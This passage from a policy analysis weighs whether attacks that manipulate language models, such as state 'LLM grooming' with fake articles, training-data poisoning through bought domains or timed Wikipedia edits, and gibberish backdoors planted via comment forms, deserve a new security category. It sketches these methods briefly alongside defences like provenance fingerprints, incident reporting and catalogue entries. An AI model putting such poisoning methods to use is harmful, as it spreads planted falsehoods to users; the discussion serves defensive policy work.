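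Buying a domain is legal and persuades nobody, so it doesn't clearly meet the usual test for either a cyber operation or an influence operation. In this case Hershkovitz is right that something falls between the two. A backdoor that an attacker plants through open comment forms to make a model produce gibberish also falls between them. These are the most clearly new attacks, but they are also the weakest evidence for a new category, because they all come from researchers and none is known to have been part of a state's campaign against a commercial language model. The known campaigns mostly consist of publishing false stories for search tools to pick up, which has much closer precedents.

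### Cognitive warfare as a rival name

Some officials and researchers prefer to classify these attacks as "cognitive warfare", a contested term for hostile action aimed at how people, and in some accounts machines, perceive and decide. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Cognitive warfare* (2025), Vincent Stewart, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, was the first to use the term, in 2017, without defining it specifically.

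Later definitions have been very wide. Boyer (2025), a French colonel, quotes one from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, that combines public opinion, psychological, legal, trade, diplomatic, technological and ideological warfare. Boyer calls this approach "very broad" and compares it to *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels.

Ukrainians used the term in several ways in the autumn of 2026. In September, RBC-Ukraine's *Не просто фейки* (2026) applied it to Russian operations meant to change how Ukrainians behave. In October, Mukhina's *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* (2026) reported a warning from Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles to make them repeat Russian claims. Eight days later, Basarab's *Не все так однозначно*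 (2026) described a war on people's ability to make decisions and tell truth from lies, rather than on their opinions.

These accounts are compatible, and a country under attack has good reason to see the attacks they describe as one campaign. But the attacks call for different responses. An army can warn soldiers about messages designed to make them desert, while only an AI company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a fake article. The term "cognitive warfare" covers both without indicating which office should act first. The American definition also includes trade disputes and lawsuits, and no single office could sensibly run a country's response to all of these.

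The term is more useful in high-level strategy. Bansept (2026), in *Convaincre pour vaincre*, a paper for the French think tank IFRI, argues that France has solid foundations in this field but lacks a guiding concept for collective action. Bansept's examples include the Sahel, where disinformation discredited a French military operation and contributed to France's withdrawal. A shared concept might have helped soldiers, diplomats and broadcasters plan together there, though it would not have helped them classify individual web pages.

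Other new names have the same problem. InCyber reports that Tariq Krim, a French technology entrepreneur, prefers the term "epistemic warfare" for poisoning language models before people have formed an opinion. This term is narrower and fits LLM grooming fairly well. But "warfare" suggests a military response to conduct that usually stays far below armed conflict, and the term would fit badly if the publisher were a company trying to sell its products.

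### What a separate category would add

The most useful addition would probably be rules on provenance, or records of where data came from and what has happened to it since. Hershkovitz wants agencies to require such controls while developers are building datasets and models, rather than at deployment. A dataset's maintainer could, for instance, publish a digital fingerprint of every picture on its list, so developers would notice if a new owner of the domain hosting a picture had replaced it. Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order, which would make it harder to time a false edit.

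A matching fingerprint or digital signature doesn't show that an article is true, so a developer also has to judge the source. Few developers seem to have tried this systematically. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, TildeOpen's developers believed in 2026 that their way of filtering state propaganda out of a language model's training data was new. A legal duty to filter would force every developer to judge sources, including small developers that can't afford to check what they have thrown away. A duty to keep records and act on credible warnings would be easier to meet.

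A new category could also improve incident reporting. Companies report break-ins and diplomats count suspicious posts, but both may miss a chatbot that repeats a planted story in private conversations. A useful report would give the planted text and its web address, the models affected, whether they retrieved the text or learned it in training, and how the company responded. Other companies could then check their own data. Bertuzzi reported that an EU official has already asked AI companies to cooperate on detecting grooming. The companies could start without a new category, but having one would make it easier to turn that request into an obligation.

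The reporting obligation would need a threshold, because chatbots often give wrong answers and a regulator would learn little from a report on each one. Companies might report only cases where they have evidence that someone planted the text and that it changed answers for many users.

Joint teams would help with the evidence. An influence analyst may know that four websites have the same hidden owner, and an engineer may know that all four are in a training dataset. Neither fact is enough evidence alone. Hershkovitz's work is a small example of this cooperation, since Israel's National Cyber Directorate and defence ministry supported it as part of a project on foreign influence. He also recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. Such exercises need both kinds of specialist but hardly require a new legal term.

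### What it would cost

Campaigns will cross the boundary of any new category. *Puppets or partners?* describes "cyborg propaganda", in which organisers use AI to give many real supporters differently worded versions of the same message. The messages are for human readers, but crawlers may later copy them into training data, which the paper treats as a further risk, "distinct from direct persuasion effects". The distinction is sound, but if a government assigned persuasion and training-data contamination to different offices, two teams would investigate the same organisers, posts and payments, and would need extra meetings to combine their findings.

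A new office could also inflate the threat through how it counts attacks. If it counted every article published for AI models to find, the Pravda network would be carrying out about 10,000 attacks a day, assuming the network really writes for machines. If the office counted only articles proven to have changed a commercial model's weights, the total so far would be zero. It could honestly report either number, but if it needed a budget, it would have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

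An attempt to manipulate AI models is weak evidence that the manipulation worked. According to Anton Kratiuk's summary of a Bloomberg report, Russia's plan to use fake Wikipedia-style sites did not work in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues warn against "overstating the threat of manipulation over AI by hostile actors" and would rather see more trustworthy material on neglected subjects. Their advice is good even if they underestimate the threat, because better local reporting fills a data void whether or not anyone planned to exploit it.

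Fear of information attacks on AI models can itself do damage. In *The NextGen Information Environment*, a report for NATO's StratCom centre, Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (2026) call the poisoning of Western open-source models a "new front in information warfare". They expect adversaries to write material for machines instead of people. They also think fear of poisoning might cause parts of society to lose trust in AI systems. If so, a hostile state could benefit from that fear without carrying out many attacks. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili based their forecasts on expert discussions and don't claim to be certain, so a ministry should not treat the forecasts as a count of past attacks.

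Hershkovitz gives a historical reason for caution. In the 1990s, American strategists expected new technology to give them "information dominance", while engineers disagreed about what it could do. He sees the same gap between officials' rhetoric and technical reality in AI, and hopes his model will narrow it. But a new category could widen the gap if officials adopted the name and ignored the difference between a page a chatbot looks up and text in its training data.

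### Adding a technique to the existing catalogues

A simpler option is to treat these attacks as new techniques within existing categories. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, described LLM grooming as a novel strategy for foreign information manipulation when it invited a researcher from the American Sunlight Project to speak. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of research, similarly lists data poisoning alongside the manipulation of comments and social networks. In its examples, fabricated posts can mislead models that learn from how posts spread.

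DISARM, the catalogue of influence techniques, could include an entry for publishing text so that AI models will learn or retrieve it. That entry could link to the matching entry in MITRE's ATLAS, which already covers poisoned training data. An analyst who found a suspicious network would record the DISARM technique, and an engineer who found the network's articles in a dataset would record the ATLAS one. The EEAS already stores its incidents in a format made for cyber threats, so both findings could go into one file. If the same network later used a backdoor, analysts could add that to the file without moving the case to another office.

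Catalogues are also easier to correct than laws. Editors can rewrite an entry when the evidence changes, whereas an agency created in 2025 to deal with LLM grooming might by now be looking for reasons to keep operating. A catalogue is less useful when nobody knows an attack's purpose. An investigator who finds gibberish in thousands of comment sections may not be able to tell whether a state, a criminal or a bored student put it there. But ATLAS describes methods, so an engineer can still record the attack and remove the text while others look for the author.

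The drawback is that a catalogue can't make anyone act. It doesn't give any office a budget or oblige developers to respond to officials. If the cyber agency and the foreign ministry each record their half of a case and wait for the other to act, the model will keep giving the false answer. A government can deal with this through an agreement between the agencies that settles in advance which one leads and when it must bring in the other. It can do so without first deciding that the threat is of a new kind.
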